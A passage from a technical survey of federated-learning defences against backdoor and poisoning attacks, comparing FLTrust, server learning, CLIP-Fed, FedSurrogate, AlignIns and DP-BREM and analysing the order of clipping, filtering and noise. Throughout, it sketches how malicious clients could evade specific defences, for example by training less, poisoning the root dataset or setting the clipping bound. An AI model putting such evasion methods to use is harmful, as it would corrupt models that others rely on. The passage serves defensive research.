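These results show that $\delta_2$ is partly a choice. Norm clipping counts as failing against eight malicious clients if the server requires 84% accuracy, but as holding if 68% is enough. The server has to make this choice without being able to measure the attack success rate. Fenaux and colleagues recommend fine-tuning until accuracy levels off, which took about 20 passes with Krum and 2,000 images. Attack success had also levelled off by then, but it did so without a first stage too, at a high rate. Stable accuracy therefore indicates that more fine-tuning won't help, but it doesn't show that the backdoor has gone.

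The clients' contribution to the final model is also unclear. On MNIST, training on the server's clean images alone gave 94.7% accuracy, against at least 97.4% for the defended federated model, so federated learning added about three points. On CIFAR-10, model replacement reduced accuracy to 10%, and fine-tuning raised it to 73.4%, close to what Krum and fine-tuning achieved against the adaptive attacks. Either the damaged model still contained much of what it had learned, or 2,000 clean images can provide most of that accuracy. Training a new model on only those images would show which explanation is right.

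### Two combinations rejected by argument

Fenaux and colleagues also judged some earlier combined defences, including FoolsGold with Krum, to be broken, but did not attack these defences. FoolsGold and Krum both look for suspicious updates, so according to the theory both should miss small deviations.

The pairing Fung and colleagues tested was FoolsGold with a Multi-Krum set to remove one update. They attacked it on MNIST with five colluding clients and a lone attacker at the same time. FoolsGold missed the lone attacker, and the colluding clients overwhelmed Multi-Krum, but together the two defences stopped both attacks. Their weaknesses are opposite, but they depend on how many clients take part in an attack, which δ doesn't measure.

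The verdict is probably still right for a well-informed lone attacker. FoolsGold would miss the attacker, and Multi-Krum removes only the most distant update, which would often be an honest one if the data is heterogeneous. The outcome is harder to predict with several malicious clients, because sending identical updates helps them against Krum but FoolsGold penalises them for it.

The other combination, pruning with fine-tuning, comes from *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020). After training, the clients vote on which neurons are least active on their data. The server prunes those neurons, stopping when accuracy on a small validation set falls too far. The clients then fine-tune the pruned model together, and the server sets unusually large weights in the same layer to zero. With one malicious client out of ten, on Fashion-MNIST's clothing images,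 these steps reduced attack success from 99.7% to 6.4% and accuracy from 88.1% to 86.4%. Without the fine-tuning, attack success fell further, to 1.9%, but so did accuracy, to 82.5%.

The defence in this experiment used only removal steps, and it worked even though the attacker amplified its updates. According to the theory, such a stack should fail against large deviations. Wu and colleagues argue that an attacker who wants to overturn correct predictions has to create extreme weights, which the server can find and delete. If they are right, some removal steps work well against forceful attacks.

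The two kinds of deletion also made up for each other's failures. On MNIST, pruning by majority vote brought attack success below 10% for only seven of 18 choices of labels. Deleting extreme weights was enough on a small network but not on a larger one, where the backdoor could spread over many spare neurons. The fine-tuning, by contrast, is meant to restore accuracy, and malicious clients take part in it. On CIFAR-10, with four malicious clients out of ten, fine-tuning raised attack success from 13.0% to 32.7%.

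An attacker could try to build a backdoor without extreme weights. Wu and colleagues tested this and report that pruning still protected the model, but they give no figures, and only a tenth of their clients were attackers. A stronger attacker might well succeed, and the one Fenaux and colleagues had already built would have been a good test.

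## The view that the server should repair as well as reject

A filter can only keep an update or drop it, and mistakes either way do harm. Dropping an honest client, as FLAME's filter often did, loses data that perhaps no other client has. Keeping a malicious client leaves a backdoor for a later stage to deal with. A stricter filter keeps fewer malicious clients but drops more honest ones.

Some designs therefore add a correction, a stage that changes the updates or the merged model instead of excluding clients. Clipped super-fine-tuning is a correction that the server applies once, after training. The designs below make corrections in every round, so that clients don't keep training on a damaged model. To make corrections, the server needs a reference for what a good model looks like, which it can get from its own data, an outside model, or the clients it trusts.

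### A reference update from a hundred examples

In *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020), the server collects a small clean dataset, called the root dataset, and trains on it in every round as a client would. The root dataset has 100 examples by default, few enough for a company's employees to produce and label by hand.

Training on the root dataset gives the server an update of its own, $\Delta_0$. The server then gives each client *k* a trust score, which is the cosine of the angle between the client's update and $\Delta_0$, or zero if the cosine is negative:

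$$T_k = \max\left(0, \; \frac{\Delta_k \cdot \Delta_0}{\|\Delta_k\| \, \|\Delta_0\|}\right)$$

It rescales every update to the length of $\Delta_0$ and takes an average weighted by trust:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\sum_k T_k} \sum_k T_k \, \frac{\|\Delta_0\|}{\|\Delta_k\|} \, \Delta_k$$

Suppose a model has two parameters and the server's own update is (1, 0). A client that sends (2, 0) gets a trust score of 1, and its update shrinks to (1, 0). A client that sends (3, 4) gets a score of 0.6, and its update shrinks to (0.6, 0.8). A malicious client that sends (−50, 0) gets a score of 0. The average of the updates, weighted by trust score, is (0.85, 0.3). An honest client that sends (0, 1) would also get a score of 0, so FLTrust can exclude an honest client whose data has nothing in common with the root dataset.

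FLTrust rejects some updates, gives others less weight and corrects the length of the rest, but it never corrects an update's direction. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2026) takes graded trust further by learning the weights.

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust with parts removed, on MNIST with moderately uneven data and 20 malicious clients out of 100. Without the cutoff at zero, the error rate was 28% with no attack and at least 90% under every attack. Without rescaling, an attack that multiplies its updates by 100 raised the error rate to 94%. The full method's error rate was 5% or 6% throughout. Rescaling also lengthens short updates, on the theory that they are more likely to be honest, but this hardly mattered, since shrinking only the long ones gave an error rate of 6%.

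The clients were still worth having. A model trained on the root dataset alone had an error rate of 21%.

Because the reference comes from outside the clients, FLTrust doesn't need an honest majority. On the same data, it withstood existing untargeted attacks with up to 90% of clients malicious, and an attack optimised for FLTrust with a little over 40%. On CIFAR-10, it withstood the optimised attack with up to 60%. Cao and colleagues also prove an error bound for any number of malicious clients, assuming a strongly convex loss and a root dataset drawn from the same distribution as the clients' data. The bound grows with the square root of the ratio of parameters to root examples. With a million parameters and 100 examples, it multiplies the noise in the data by about 190, so it is of little use for neural networks.

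The evidence that FLTrust stops backdoors is weaker than it looks. Cao and colleagues report attack success of at most 3% on six datasets, but their backdoor attack relied on enormous updates, which rescaling cancels. Gai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach*, tested FLTrust on CIFAR-10 against clients that only poisoned their training data. The backdoor succeeded 84.8% of the time, and a distributed one 46.7%. Their set-up differed in other ways too, but the result makes sense because a client that trains on a mixture of clean and poisoned images sends an update that points largely in the right direction, and FLTrust gives it a correspondingly high trust score.

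The root dataset also has to resemble the clients' data. Cao and colleagues drew a growing share of the 100 examples from a single class and ran the optimised attack again. These are the error rates, in per cent:

| Share from one class | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, attacked | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 5 | 6 | 18 | 20 |
| 40% | 6 | 8 | 18 | 27 |
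| 60% | 8 | 13 | 21 | 68 |
| 80% | 11 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

A moderate bias in the root dataset does little harm until somebody attacks, so an operator could easily miss it. With 60% of the root examples from one class, the CIFAR-10 model is only three points worse than normal when there is no attack. Cao and colleagues also concede that FLTrust may fail if an insider poisons the root dataset.

### Training on the server's data after aggregation

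In *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning*, Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026) use the server's data to filter client updates, as FLTrust does, and then also train the merged model on it. They assume less about the quality of that data than FLTrust does.

A round starts with the filter. Let $f_0$ be the loss on the server's data, and $\nabla f_0$ its gradient at the current model. The server scores each update by

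$$s_k = -\Delta_k \cdot \nabla f_0 - \rho \|\Delta_k\|^2$$

The first term estimates how much the update would reduce the server's loss, and the second penalises long updates. The server drops the lowest-scoring half of the updates. Mai and colleagues also tried a simpler filter, based only on angle, that drops any update more than 90 degrees from the direction that reduces the server's loss.

The server next takes the geometric median of the remaining updates and clips the result to a length of 1. Most stacks clip the clients' updates before merging them. Clipping the merged update instead limits how far the model can move in a round where malicious clients still outnumber honest ones after the filter, but it also slows learning from honest updates. To offset this, the server finally trains the merged model for ten small steps on its own data, with a weight γ that sets how strongly this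 data counts.

Mai and colleagues deliberately gave the server poor data. For the task with 45 classes of handwritten letters and digits (EMNIST), the server had 900 images of characters in a computer's cursive font. For CIFAR-10, it had 900 photos from another collection that contained no frogs, one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The best model they could train on this data alone reached about 22% accuracy on either task.

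In each round, the server sampled 20 clients from a pool of 1,000 for CIFAR-10 or 450 for EMNIST. Half of the malicious clients reversed their updates and the other half trained on wrong labels. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the loss-based filter and γ = 0.05. All four versions include the geometric median and clipping.

| Stages added | No malicious clients | 30% malicious | 60% malicious |
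|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8 | 66.1 | 9.0 |
| Filter | 71.7 | 56.6 | 9.9 |
| Server training | 74.1 | 66.3 | 9.3 |
| Both | 71.6 | 70.3 | 53.6 |

This is unusually clear evidence for combining rejection with repair. With 30% malicious clients, the filter alone lowered accuracy by almost ten points, because the geometric median could already handle the attack and the filter discarded honest updates. Server training alone had almost no effect. Together they raised accuracy by four points at 30%, and at 60% they improved the model from useless to mediocre. On EMNIST with more skewed data and 60% malicious clients, the combination reached 77.3% (with γ = 0.1), while the filter alone left accuracy at chance level.

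It is unclear why the filter needs server training. With 12 malicious clients out of 20, a perfect filter would remove ten of them and leave two among the remaining ten, which a geometric median can handle. Mai and colleagues say that so many malicious clients make filtering harder, but there were just as many when server training was on. Perhaps this is because the filter depends on the slope of the server's loss at the current model. Without server training to correct the model, a few bad rounds may move it to a point where that slope is a poor guide.

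Errors in one stage can also cause errors in the other, since both rely on the same flawed data. With the angle-based filter, γ = 1 and less skewed EMNIST data, accuracy fell to 61.1% with no attacker, compared with 85.5% for server training without a filter. Mai and colleagues explain that server training had moved the model to a point that suited the server's 900 images. From there, the honest clients' updates pointed the wrong way by the server's standards, so the filter rejected them and learning stopped. The loss-based filter avoids a complete standstill because it always keeps half of the updates.

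γ is not as easy to choose as Mai and colleagues suggest. They say that values from 0.05 to 1 seem to work, but in their results with 60% malicious clients and the same degree of skew, 0.05 was the best setting on CIFAR-10 and gave only 20.7% accuracy on EMNIST, compared with 79.9% at 0.2.

When Cao and colleagues tested a version of FLTrust that included the server's own update in the average with full trust, the error rate rose only slightly under most attacks, but it reached 94% under the attack optimised for FLTrust. They blame the small root dataset for diluting the honest clients' contribution, but that would explain the slight increases better than the jump to 94%. Mai and colleagues add the server's contribution after aggregation instead, which may be safer, but they didn't test backdoors or an attacker that knew the defence. An attacker could send updates that both reduce the server's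 loss and carry a backdoor, and neither the filter nor 900 clean images would necessarily stop it.

### Cleaning the model with outside knowledge

Gai and colleagues propose CLIP-Fed, a defence against backdoors that requires no real data on the server. It relies on CLIP, an existing model that was trained to match images with text and can classify pictures it wasn't trained on. The server uses a generative model to create pictures of each class, such as a frog partly hidden by leaves. It then adds noise to the image frequencies that a visible trigger would disturb most, to imitate unknown triggers.

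In each round, the server filters the clients' models with HDBSCAN, the clustering algorithm in FLAME, and averages the ones it keeps. It then retrains the average in two steps. One adjusts the part of the network that extracts features, so that its description of each generated image moves closer to CLIP's description of that class and further from the other classes. The other trains the whole model to give the same predictions as CLIP, by minimising

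$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}} + \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\text{CLIP} \,\|\, \text{model})$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's predicted probabilities are from CLIP's, and β sets the balance.

On CIFAR-10, CLIP-Fed reduced an ordinary backdoor's success from 96.1% to 2.8%. In a separate comparison, attack success was 6.3% without adjusting features, 7.4% without matching predictions and 2.6% with both. All of these versions kept the filter, so the comparison doesn't test whether cleaning alone would be enough. The results with more attackers suggest that cleaning accounts for much of the protection. On a version of CIFAR-10 with very uneven class sizes, raising the share of attackers from 20% to 40% increased attack success from 5.2% to 10.6% against FLAME, but only from 4.5% to 4.9% against CLIP-Fed.

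Accuracy on CIFAR-10 also rose, from 78.9% with no defence to 81.5%. A defence can't normally improve on an undefended model whose ordinary accuracy the attack has barely reduced, so the gain presumably comes from CLIP's pre-training. Relying on CLIP makes comparisons with other defences uneven and limits where the method applies. CLIP can help with pictures of frogs and aeroplanes, but it would be little help with network traffic, on which FLAME was tested. The server must also trust CLIP and the image generator, since any backdoor in CLIP could pass to the models it corrects.

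### Repairing updates with parts from other clients

*FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) uses no trusted data and draws its repairs from the clients themselves. It mainly aims to reduce the false-positive rate, the share of honest clients that a filter wrongly flags. It assumes that most clients are honest.

The server starts by looking for the layers of the network on which clients disagree most. For each layer ℓ, it averages the cosine distance between every pair of the *n* clients' updates:

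$$d_\ell = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - \cos(\Delta_i^\ell, \Delta_j^\ell)\right)$$

It calls the five layers with the highest values critical and runs HDBSCAN only on those. The idea is that a backdoor sits in a few layers and would be hard to detect among millions of harmless parameters elsewhere. But $d_\ell$ measures any disagreement, including disagreement caused by honest clients with unusual data. On the four-layer network used for MNIST, picking five layers would presumably select everything, unless the method counts parts of a layer separately.

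Clients outside the main cluster become suspects, and a second check then looks for mistakes in both directions. On a fixed set of deeper layers, it computes a score that works out as

$$s_k = \cos(\Delta_k - \bar{\Delta}, \; \bar{\Delta})$$

where $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average of all the clients' updates, weighted by how much data they have. The server rescales the scores to between 0 and 1 and averages them over rounds, so that one odd round doesn't condemn anybody. Trusted clients with exceptionally high scores become suspects. Suspects return to the trusted group if their score is no higher than 0.4 or the suspects' median, whichever is lower.

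The paper's text describes a high score as a sign of honesty, but its algorithm treats a high score as suspicious. The algorithm is probably the correct version, because malicious clients in the experiments trained for five passes over their data and honest clients for two, which would tend to make malicious updates longer and raise their scores. For example, if 16 honest clients send an update of 1 and four malicious clients send 2, the average is 1.2, so the honest clients fall below it and score −1, while the malicious ones exceed it and score +1. This weakens the tests, since the check may have been detecting the extra training as much as the backdoor, and an attacker could try to evade it by training less.

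The server repairs the models of clients it still considers malicious instead of discarding them. For each one, it finds the trusted client with the most similar critical layers and copies those layers into the flagged client's model, leaving the other layers unchanged. In the final average, trusted clients have a weight of 1, readmitted clients 0.7 and repaired clients 0.3.

Abacha and colleagues compared FedSurrogate with seven other defences on moderately skewed data, with 20 clients, four of them malicious. The table gives the results for FLAME, the only one of the seven that stopped the backdoors on all of these datasets without ruining the model. Attack success and accuracy are averages over three backdoor attacks.

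| Dataset | Defence | Honest clients flagged | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | FLAME | 31–32% | 0.2% | 86.8% |
| | FedSurrogate | 1% | 0.2% | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | FLAME | 32% | 1.8% | 83.3% |
| | FedSurrogate | 5–9% | 1.8% | 87.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | FLAME | 32% | 0.3% | 56.8% |
| | FedSurrogate | 2–8% | 0.2% | 66.7% |

FedSurrogate and FLAME stopped the backdoors about equally well, but FedSurrogate kept more of the model's accuracy, which was 90.1% on CIFAR-10 and 69.8% on CIFAR-100 without any defence. The noise FLAME adds may explain part of the difference.

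FLAME's false-positive rate barely changes between datasets, perhaps because of its minimum cluster size. With 20 clients, the smallest cluster it can accept has 11 members. If it always accepts a cluster of that size, it rejects nine clients, made up of the four malicious ones and five of the 16 honest ones (31%). A filter that accepts only a bare majority will reject honest clients whenever attackers are few, which leaves a second check with many of them to readmit.

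That check's cutoff never exceeds the suspects' median score, so the server can readmit only about half of them. In a round with no attackers, the other half would remain wrongly rejected.

Abacha and colleagues added the defence's components one at a time on CIFAR-10, and each one improved accuracy. The largest gain, 1.56 points, came from readmitting suspects that had been wrongly excluded, while replacing layers added less.

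They also tested attackers who knew the defence. Two attacks disguised the direction of the malicious updates, and neither succeeded more than 2.6% of the time. A third, from earlier work, poisons only the layers a backdoor needs. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded 1.1% of the time, but it raised the false-positive rate to 16.4% and lowered accuracy to 84.7%. That could be enough for an attacker who only wants honest clients excluded.

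### When the verdict is wrong

Replacing layers discards less of a wrongly flagged client's model than excluding the client would. But it removes the critical layers, on which clients disagree most, and these are likely to hold whatever made the client's data unusual. The donor's layers add nothing new, because in the critical layers the procedure is equivalent to excluding the flagged client and raising the donor's weight from 1 to 1.3. The server still has 20 contributors, but it loses the variety that Abacha and colleagues want to preserve.

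A missed attacker is more dangerous. Suppose the server catches three of four malicious clients that share a backdoor. It then looks for the trusted client most similar to each of the three in the critical layers. The best match may well be the fourth attacker, in which case the repair would copy the backdoor back into the models it was supposed to clean. If all three repairs use that attacker as the donor, its weight in those layers rises from 1 to 1.9. Its share of the average is then 10.6%, compared with 5.9% if the server had only excluded the other three.

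This would have been rare in the main experiments, where the server caught at least 98.8% of the malicious clients, but it could matter more with more attackers. Attack success on CIFAR-10 stayed below 1.6% with up to 35% of clients malicious, then rose to 15.3% at 40% and 74.9% at 45%. False rejections did not rise in the same way, and Abacha and colleagues attribute the failure to missed attackers. They didn't check how often a missed attacker served as a donor.

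The choice of donor also affects accuracy. Picking donors by straight-line distance instead of angle lowered accuracy by 2.06 points, more than any single component of the defence had added. If those gains carry over, a badly chosen donor is worse than no repair. Excluding flagged clients would remove both risks, and on CIFAR-10 it would probably lower accuracy by less than 1.56 points.

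## Whether the order of the stages matters

FLAME clips each update before averaging, while Mai and colleagues clip the merged update. Other designs clip before they filter, or have clients add noise before sending their updates. Some stages have a fixed position. Filtering and the nearest neighbour mixing of Allouah and colleagues both need several separate updates, so they have to run before aggregation. Fine-tuning needs a merged model, so it has to come after. Clipping and noising can go in either place, because they work on either a single update or the aggregate.

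No published experiment appears to compare two orders of the same stages with the same settings. Arguments for any particular order therefore rely on arithmetic and on experiments that changed something else along with the order.

### Clipping and filtering

Clipping shortens an update without changing its direction, so a filter that uses only the angles between updates gives the same result whether clipping comes before or after it. A filter that uses distances may give different results depending on the order.

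Suppose four honest clients send (1, 0), (0.95, 0), (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, −0.1), and a malicious client sends (0, 10). Clipping with a bound of 1 shrinks the malicious update to (0, 1) and leaves the others unchanged.

| | Before clipping | After clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between malicious and honest updates | 84° to 96° | 84° to 96° |
| Distance between malicious and honest updates | 9.9 to 10.1 | 1.3 to 1.4 |
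| Largest distance between two honest updates | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A distance-based filter would still catch the malicious update here because the honest updates are so close together, but it might not if they varied more. For example, a malicious update of (8, 6) is 9.2 from (1, 0), but clipping it to length 1 gives (0.8, 0.6), which is only 0.63 from (1, 0). If honest updates are often 0.7 apart, the clipped update is no farther away than many honest ones.

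When clipping brings every update to the same length *C*, the squared distance between two of them is

$$2C^2(1 - \cos\theta)$$

where θ is the angle between them. The distances then contain nothing that the angles don't, so a stack that clips and then runs both a distance filter and an angle filter is running one test twice. A distance-based filter should usually go before clipping. The harm from getting this wrong is limited, though, since anything that slips through has a length of at most *C*.

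The rule about angles holds only if the filter compares updates. The FLAME algorithm, as Nguyen and colleagues published it, compares whole models, and clipping changes the angles between those, so the order matters. Suppose the global model is (10, 0). An honest update of (1, 0) gives the model (11, 0), and the malicious update of (0, 10) gives (10, 10), at a cosine distance of 0.29 from the honest model. If the server first clips updates to length 1, the malicious model becomes (10, 1), and the distance falls to 0.005.

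AlignIns, a more recent filter from *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2025), has no such problem. It takes two measurements of each update. The first is the cosine of the angle between the update and the current global model. The second is how many of the 30% of parameters that the update changes most move in the same direction, up or down, as they do for most clients. The server rejects an update if either measurement is more than one standard deviation from the median. Clipping multiplies every parameter of an update by the same positive number, which leaves the angle, the sign of each change and the choice of the top 30% unchanged. Xu and colleagues state that clipping first would not affect the filter's results. They didn't test this, but it follows from their formulas.

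In *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023) built ClippedClustering from a defence that sorts updates into two groups by angle and averages the larger group. An attacker can beat that defence by lengthening an update without changing its direction, so they added clipping before the grouping. Their bound is the median length of all updates clients have sent so far in training. Because clipping doesn't change an update's angle and the bound doesn't depend on the grouping, the server could clip after grouping and get exactly the same model.

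Their experiments compare training with and without clipping, but they don't test moving it to a different place in the order. On CIFAR-10, with five malicious clients out of 20 and similar data on every client, clipping raised accuracy from 10% to 78.4% against an attack that sent greatly enlarged updates pointing against the honest average. In a version of training where clients send a single gradient per round, clipping lowered accuracy from 77.5% to 10% under the small coordinated shifts devised by Baruch's group. Clipping can't have changed how the server grouped any given set of updates, so it must have lowered accuracy by changing their lengths, which then altered the course of training.

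### Where the clipping bound comes from

Even with an angle-based filter, filtering first can change the outcome if the server calculates the clipping bound from whatever the filter lets through.

Suppose five honest clients send updates of length 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4, and four malicious clients send updates of length 5. The filter wrongly admits all four malicious updates, along with only the honest one of length 1.0. The median length is 1.4 for all nine updates but 5 for the five admitted ones. If the malicious updates all point the same way, they add 4 × 1.4 / 5 = 1.12 to the average when the clipping bound is 1.4. When the bound is 5, clipping changes none of the admitted updates, and the malicious ones add 4 × 5 / 5 = 4.

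Nguyen and colleagues compute FLAME's median update length over all clients for this reason. FLAME filters before it clips, so a server can have this protection without clipping first, as long as it records the update lengths before discarding any updates.

AlignIns uses the median of the admitted updates. Xu and colleagues argue that this makes honest clients more likely to determine the median. That is true when the filter works, but the gain is small. If the filter in the example admitted only the five honest clients, the bound would be 1.2 instead of 1.4, but there would be no malicious update left to clip. If it also admitted one malicious client, the bound would be 1.25, and that client would add 0.21 to the average instead of 0.23. But using only the admitted updates risks the jump in the bound from 1.4 to 5.

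Filtering first could give a clearly better result in a round where malicious clients are the majority and the filter still catches them. With five malicious clients out of nine, the median over all clients is 5 whatever the filter does. A filter that compares clients with one another, as AlignIns does, is unlikely to catch a majority, but one that compares them with the server's own data might.

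In *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025), the server shrinks any accepted update that exceeds one bound to a second, lower bound, which is the length of the shortest update from any client. In the nine-client round, this would cut the malicious updates to a length of 1.0. But a single malicious client could easily lower the second bound by sending an update of almost zero length. The server would then shrink every accepted update above the first bound to almost nothing.

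| Design | Order | Source of the bound | Bound in the nine-client round |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | filter, clip | median of all clients this round | 1.4 |
| AlignIns | filter, clip | median of admitted clients | 5 |
| ClippedClustering | clip, filter | median of all updates so far | 1.4, if earlier rounds were similar |
| *Practical Framework* | filter, clip | minimum of all clients | 1.0 |

ClippedClustering's use of history protects it, unlike the others, when random sampling happens to produce one round with a malicious majority, because hundreds of earlier rounds keep the bound where it was. But honest updates shrink as training goes on, so the bound becomes too high. If their typical length falls steadily from 2 to 1, the median over the whole history ends at about 1.5, which is 50% larger than it should be.

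The choice of bound also affects what Xu and colleagues can prove. With *n* clients, *m* of them malicious, they bound the squared distance between AlignIns's output and the honest average by

$$\left(1 + \frac{m}{n-2m}\right)\left[\left(\frac{2}{\epsilon} + 1\right)(2\bar\nu + \bar\zeta) + 8c^2\right]$$

Here $\bar\nu$ and $\bar\zeta$ measure the randomness of honest training and the differences between honest clients, ε is a small positive number with *m* < *n*/(3 + ε), and *c* is the clipping bound. The paper says that *c* keeps the error from exploding when malicious updates are large. But the theorem assumes only that the filter admits at least *n* − 2*m* clients. With 20 clients, six of them malicious, the filter could admit as few as eight, including all six malicious ones. Those six would then control the median and could make *c* as large as they liked, so the bound would limit nothing.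 Taking *c* from all 20 clients, as FLAME does, would close this gap.

It is harder to say how likely this is in practice. If honest measurements followed a bell curve, 68% would lie within one standard deviation of the median, and about 47% would pass both checks if the checks were independent. Of 14 honest clients, six or seven would remain, against up to six malicious ones. Xu and colleagues report only a minor decline with 30% of clients malicious, but their enlargement attack only doubled the malicious updates, so even a bound set by the attackers could not have been very high.

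Clipping clearly matters in AlignIns. On CIFAR-10 with heterogeneous data and four malicious clients out of 20, attack success was 47.0% with the two checks alone. Adding clipping cut it to 1.7%, while main-task accuracy fell from 83.7% to 82.9%. With similar data on every client, attack success was about 2% with or without clipping. Clipping was therefore needed where the filter performed poorly, which is also where a bound taken from the filter's output is least reliable. Repeating that experiment with only the source of the bound changed would have been an easy and useful test.

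### Clipping before or after aggregation

The order makes a large difference when the server takes a plain average. In the toy round with updates of 0.7, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and −14, clipping to 1.5 and then averaging gives 0.5. Averaging first gives −2, which clipping cuts to −1.5. Clipping the average limits how far the model moves but doesn't correct its direction, which the malicious update has already reversed.

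A robust aggregation rule removes most of this difference. The median of the same five updates is 1.0 in either order. If three of the five clients send −14, the result is −1.5 whether the server clips before or after taking the median.

With more than one parameter, the two orders can differ again. Suppose three clients send updates of length 1 in the directions (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Each non-zero entry is about 0.71, so the coordinate-wise median is (0.71, 0.71, 0.71), which has a length of 1.22. The output is longer than 1 even if every input is clipped to 1 first, while clipping after the median would keep it within 1.

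This is why Mai and colleagues clip at the end, in case malicious clients are the majority in a round even after filtering. *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (2023) addresses the same danger by clipping the differences between successive gradients. In one of its attacks, malicious clients wait until sampling gives them a majority and then send the difference between the starting model and the current one, which would undo all the training so far. On MNIST with heterogeneous data and five malicious clients out of 20, neither a coordinate-wise median nor a geometric median withstood this attack without clipping, even though both rules ran on bucketed inputs, but training continued when clipping was added. The experiment compares clipping only with no clipping, so it supports having a limit but doesn't show at which stage to apply it.

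A server can also clip both before and after aggregation. Clipping before aggregation stops one client from dominating an average, and clipping afterwards limits how far a corrupted aggregate can move the model. But if the first clipping step uses a fixed bound, the (*f*, κ)-robustness guarantee no longer holds.

It also matters whether the client or the server does the clipping. In *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026), a design for banks and hospitals, each client clips its own update to a fixed length before sending it, and the server then applies a trimmed mean or Krum. The paper justifies clipping as a way to limit both the noise that privacy requires and how far a malicious update can stray. Clipping by honest clients serves privacy, but a malicious client can skip the step, so the server has to clip again or check the lengths to get any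 robustness from clipping.

### The order that differential privacy requires

Differential privacy fixes part of the order. Some form of clipping has to come before the noise, because clipping sets the sensitivity, which determines how much noise is needed. Later steps can't make the result less private as long as they don't use the clients' data again, so the server can fine-tune on its own data after the noise is added.

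Aggregation doesn't have to come before noising, but the result is far less noisy if it does. If each of *n* clients adds noise with standard deviation σ, the sum of their updates has noise with standard deviation √*n* σ, whereas a server that adds noise once, after aggregation, needs only σ. With 100 clients, noising first makes the standard deviation ten times larger.

The aggregation rule also affects how much noise is necessary. *DP-BREM* (Gu, Li and Xiong, 2023) illustrates this with the values 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. If one value can change by at most 1, the mean can change by 0.2 but the median by 1, so the median needs five times as much noise. With 100 values, the mean could change by 0.01, while the median could still change by 1. Robust rules such as the median protect against extreme inputs, but their output can depend heavily on a single input near the middle.

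DP-BREM therefore keeps the average and gets its robustness from clipping. It aims to protect individual records, such as one patient's data at a hospital. Each client calculates a gradient for every record in a random batch, clips each of these to a length *R* and averages them. It then blends the average with those from earlier rounds into a running average, $m_i$, called momentum. This smooths out random variation, so small malicious shifts that persist over many rounds stand out more. The server calculates

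$$\tilde m_t = \tilde m_{t-1} + \frac{1}{n}\left[\sum_i \text{Clip}_C(m_i - \tilde m_{t-1}) + \text{noise}\right]$$

It clips the difference between each client's momentum and the last aggregate, $\tilde m_{t-1}$ (centred clipping), then sums the results and adds Gaussian noise once. The bound *R* is for privacy and *C* is for robustness.

Gu and colleagues compared this with a baseline, DP-LFH, in which each client adds noise to its own gradients and the server then applies centred clipping. The comparison is the closest thing to a test of stage order in this literature.

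A rough calculation shows why adding noise before clipping is so harmful. In a model with a million parameters, an honest client's update might have a length of 1. Noise of 0.01 on each parameter adds up to a vector of length 10, almost at right angles to that update, so the noisy update has a length of about 10.05. Clipping it to 1 shrinks the useful part to about 0.1. A malicious client that skips the noise can send an update of length 1, which clipping leaves unchanged, so it has as much influence as about ten honest clients. If the noise comes after clipping, clipping leaves the honest updates unchanged too.

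The convergence analysis supports the same conclusion. Let ρ be the spread of honest gradients, *d* the number of parameters and *f* the number of malicious clients. The table shows how the error grows, ignoring constants. The last two columns use the illustrative values ρ = 1 and √*d* σ = 9.

| Where the noise goes | Growth of the error | *f* = 0 | *f* = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | $\rho\sqrt{1+f}$ | 1 | 4 |
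| Before clipping (DP-LFH) | $(\rho + \sqrt{d}\,\sigma)\sqrt{1+f}$ | 10 | 40 |
| After clipping (DP-BREM) | $\rho\sqrt{1+f+\sqrt{d}\,\sigma}$ | 3.2 | 5 |

Noise before clipping multiplies the harm that malicious clients do. Noise after clipping adds to it, and under a square root.

The experimental results are consistent with this. Gu and colleagues ran four untargeted attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters with 62 classes. As the share of malicious clients rose, DP-BREM generally lost the least accuracy of the six methods they compared, while DP-LFH's accuracy fell sharply. The two methods are identical without noise, so the noise must account for the gap. But DP-LFH adds noise earlier and also has √*n* times as much in total, because every client adds its own. The experiment can't separate these two effects. A clean test would use the same total noise in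 both methods, even though one of them would then give weaker privacy.

Even with the stages in the right order, the bound *C* must be chosen well. On FEMNIST, DP-BREM reached 62.5% accuracy with *C* = 2 and no attack. When 20% of clients sent updates opposed to the honest average, accuracy fell to 43.6% at *C* = 2 and was only 6.0% at *C* = 0.5. Against an attack that stays close to the honest updates, accuracy was higher at *C* = 0.5 (55.4%) than at *C* = 2 (47.7%).

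### Why a filter complicates the privacy bound

When the server sums clipped updates, replacing one client's update can change the total by at most 2*C*. The proof is simple because each client affects only its own term. If the server filters the updates first, a change in one client's data can also change which other clients' updates it accepts.

Imagine 11 clients with updates of length 1. Five send (1, 0), five send (0, 1), and the filter keeps only a group of at least six. The output is (1, 0) if the eleventh client sends (1, 0), and (0, 1) if it sends (0, 1). These outputs are 1.41 apart, whereas without the filter the same change would move the average by only 0.13. The filter therefore gives one client 11 times as much effect on the result, and the noise would have to be 11 times as strong to hide that effect. If the client is close to the dividing line between the groups, changing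 a single record might be enough to switch the output.

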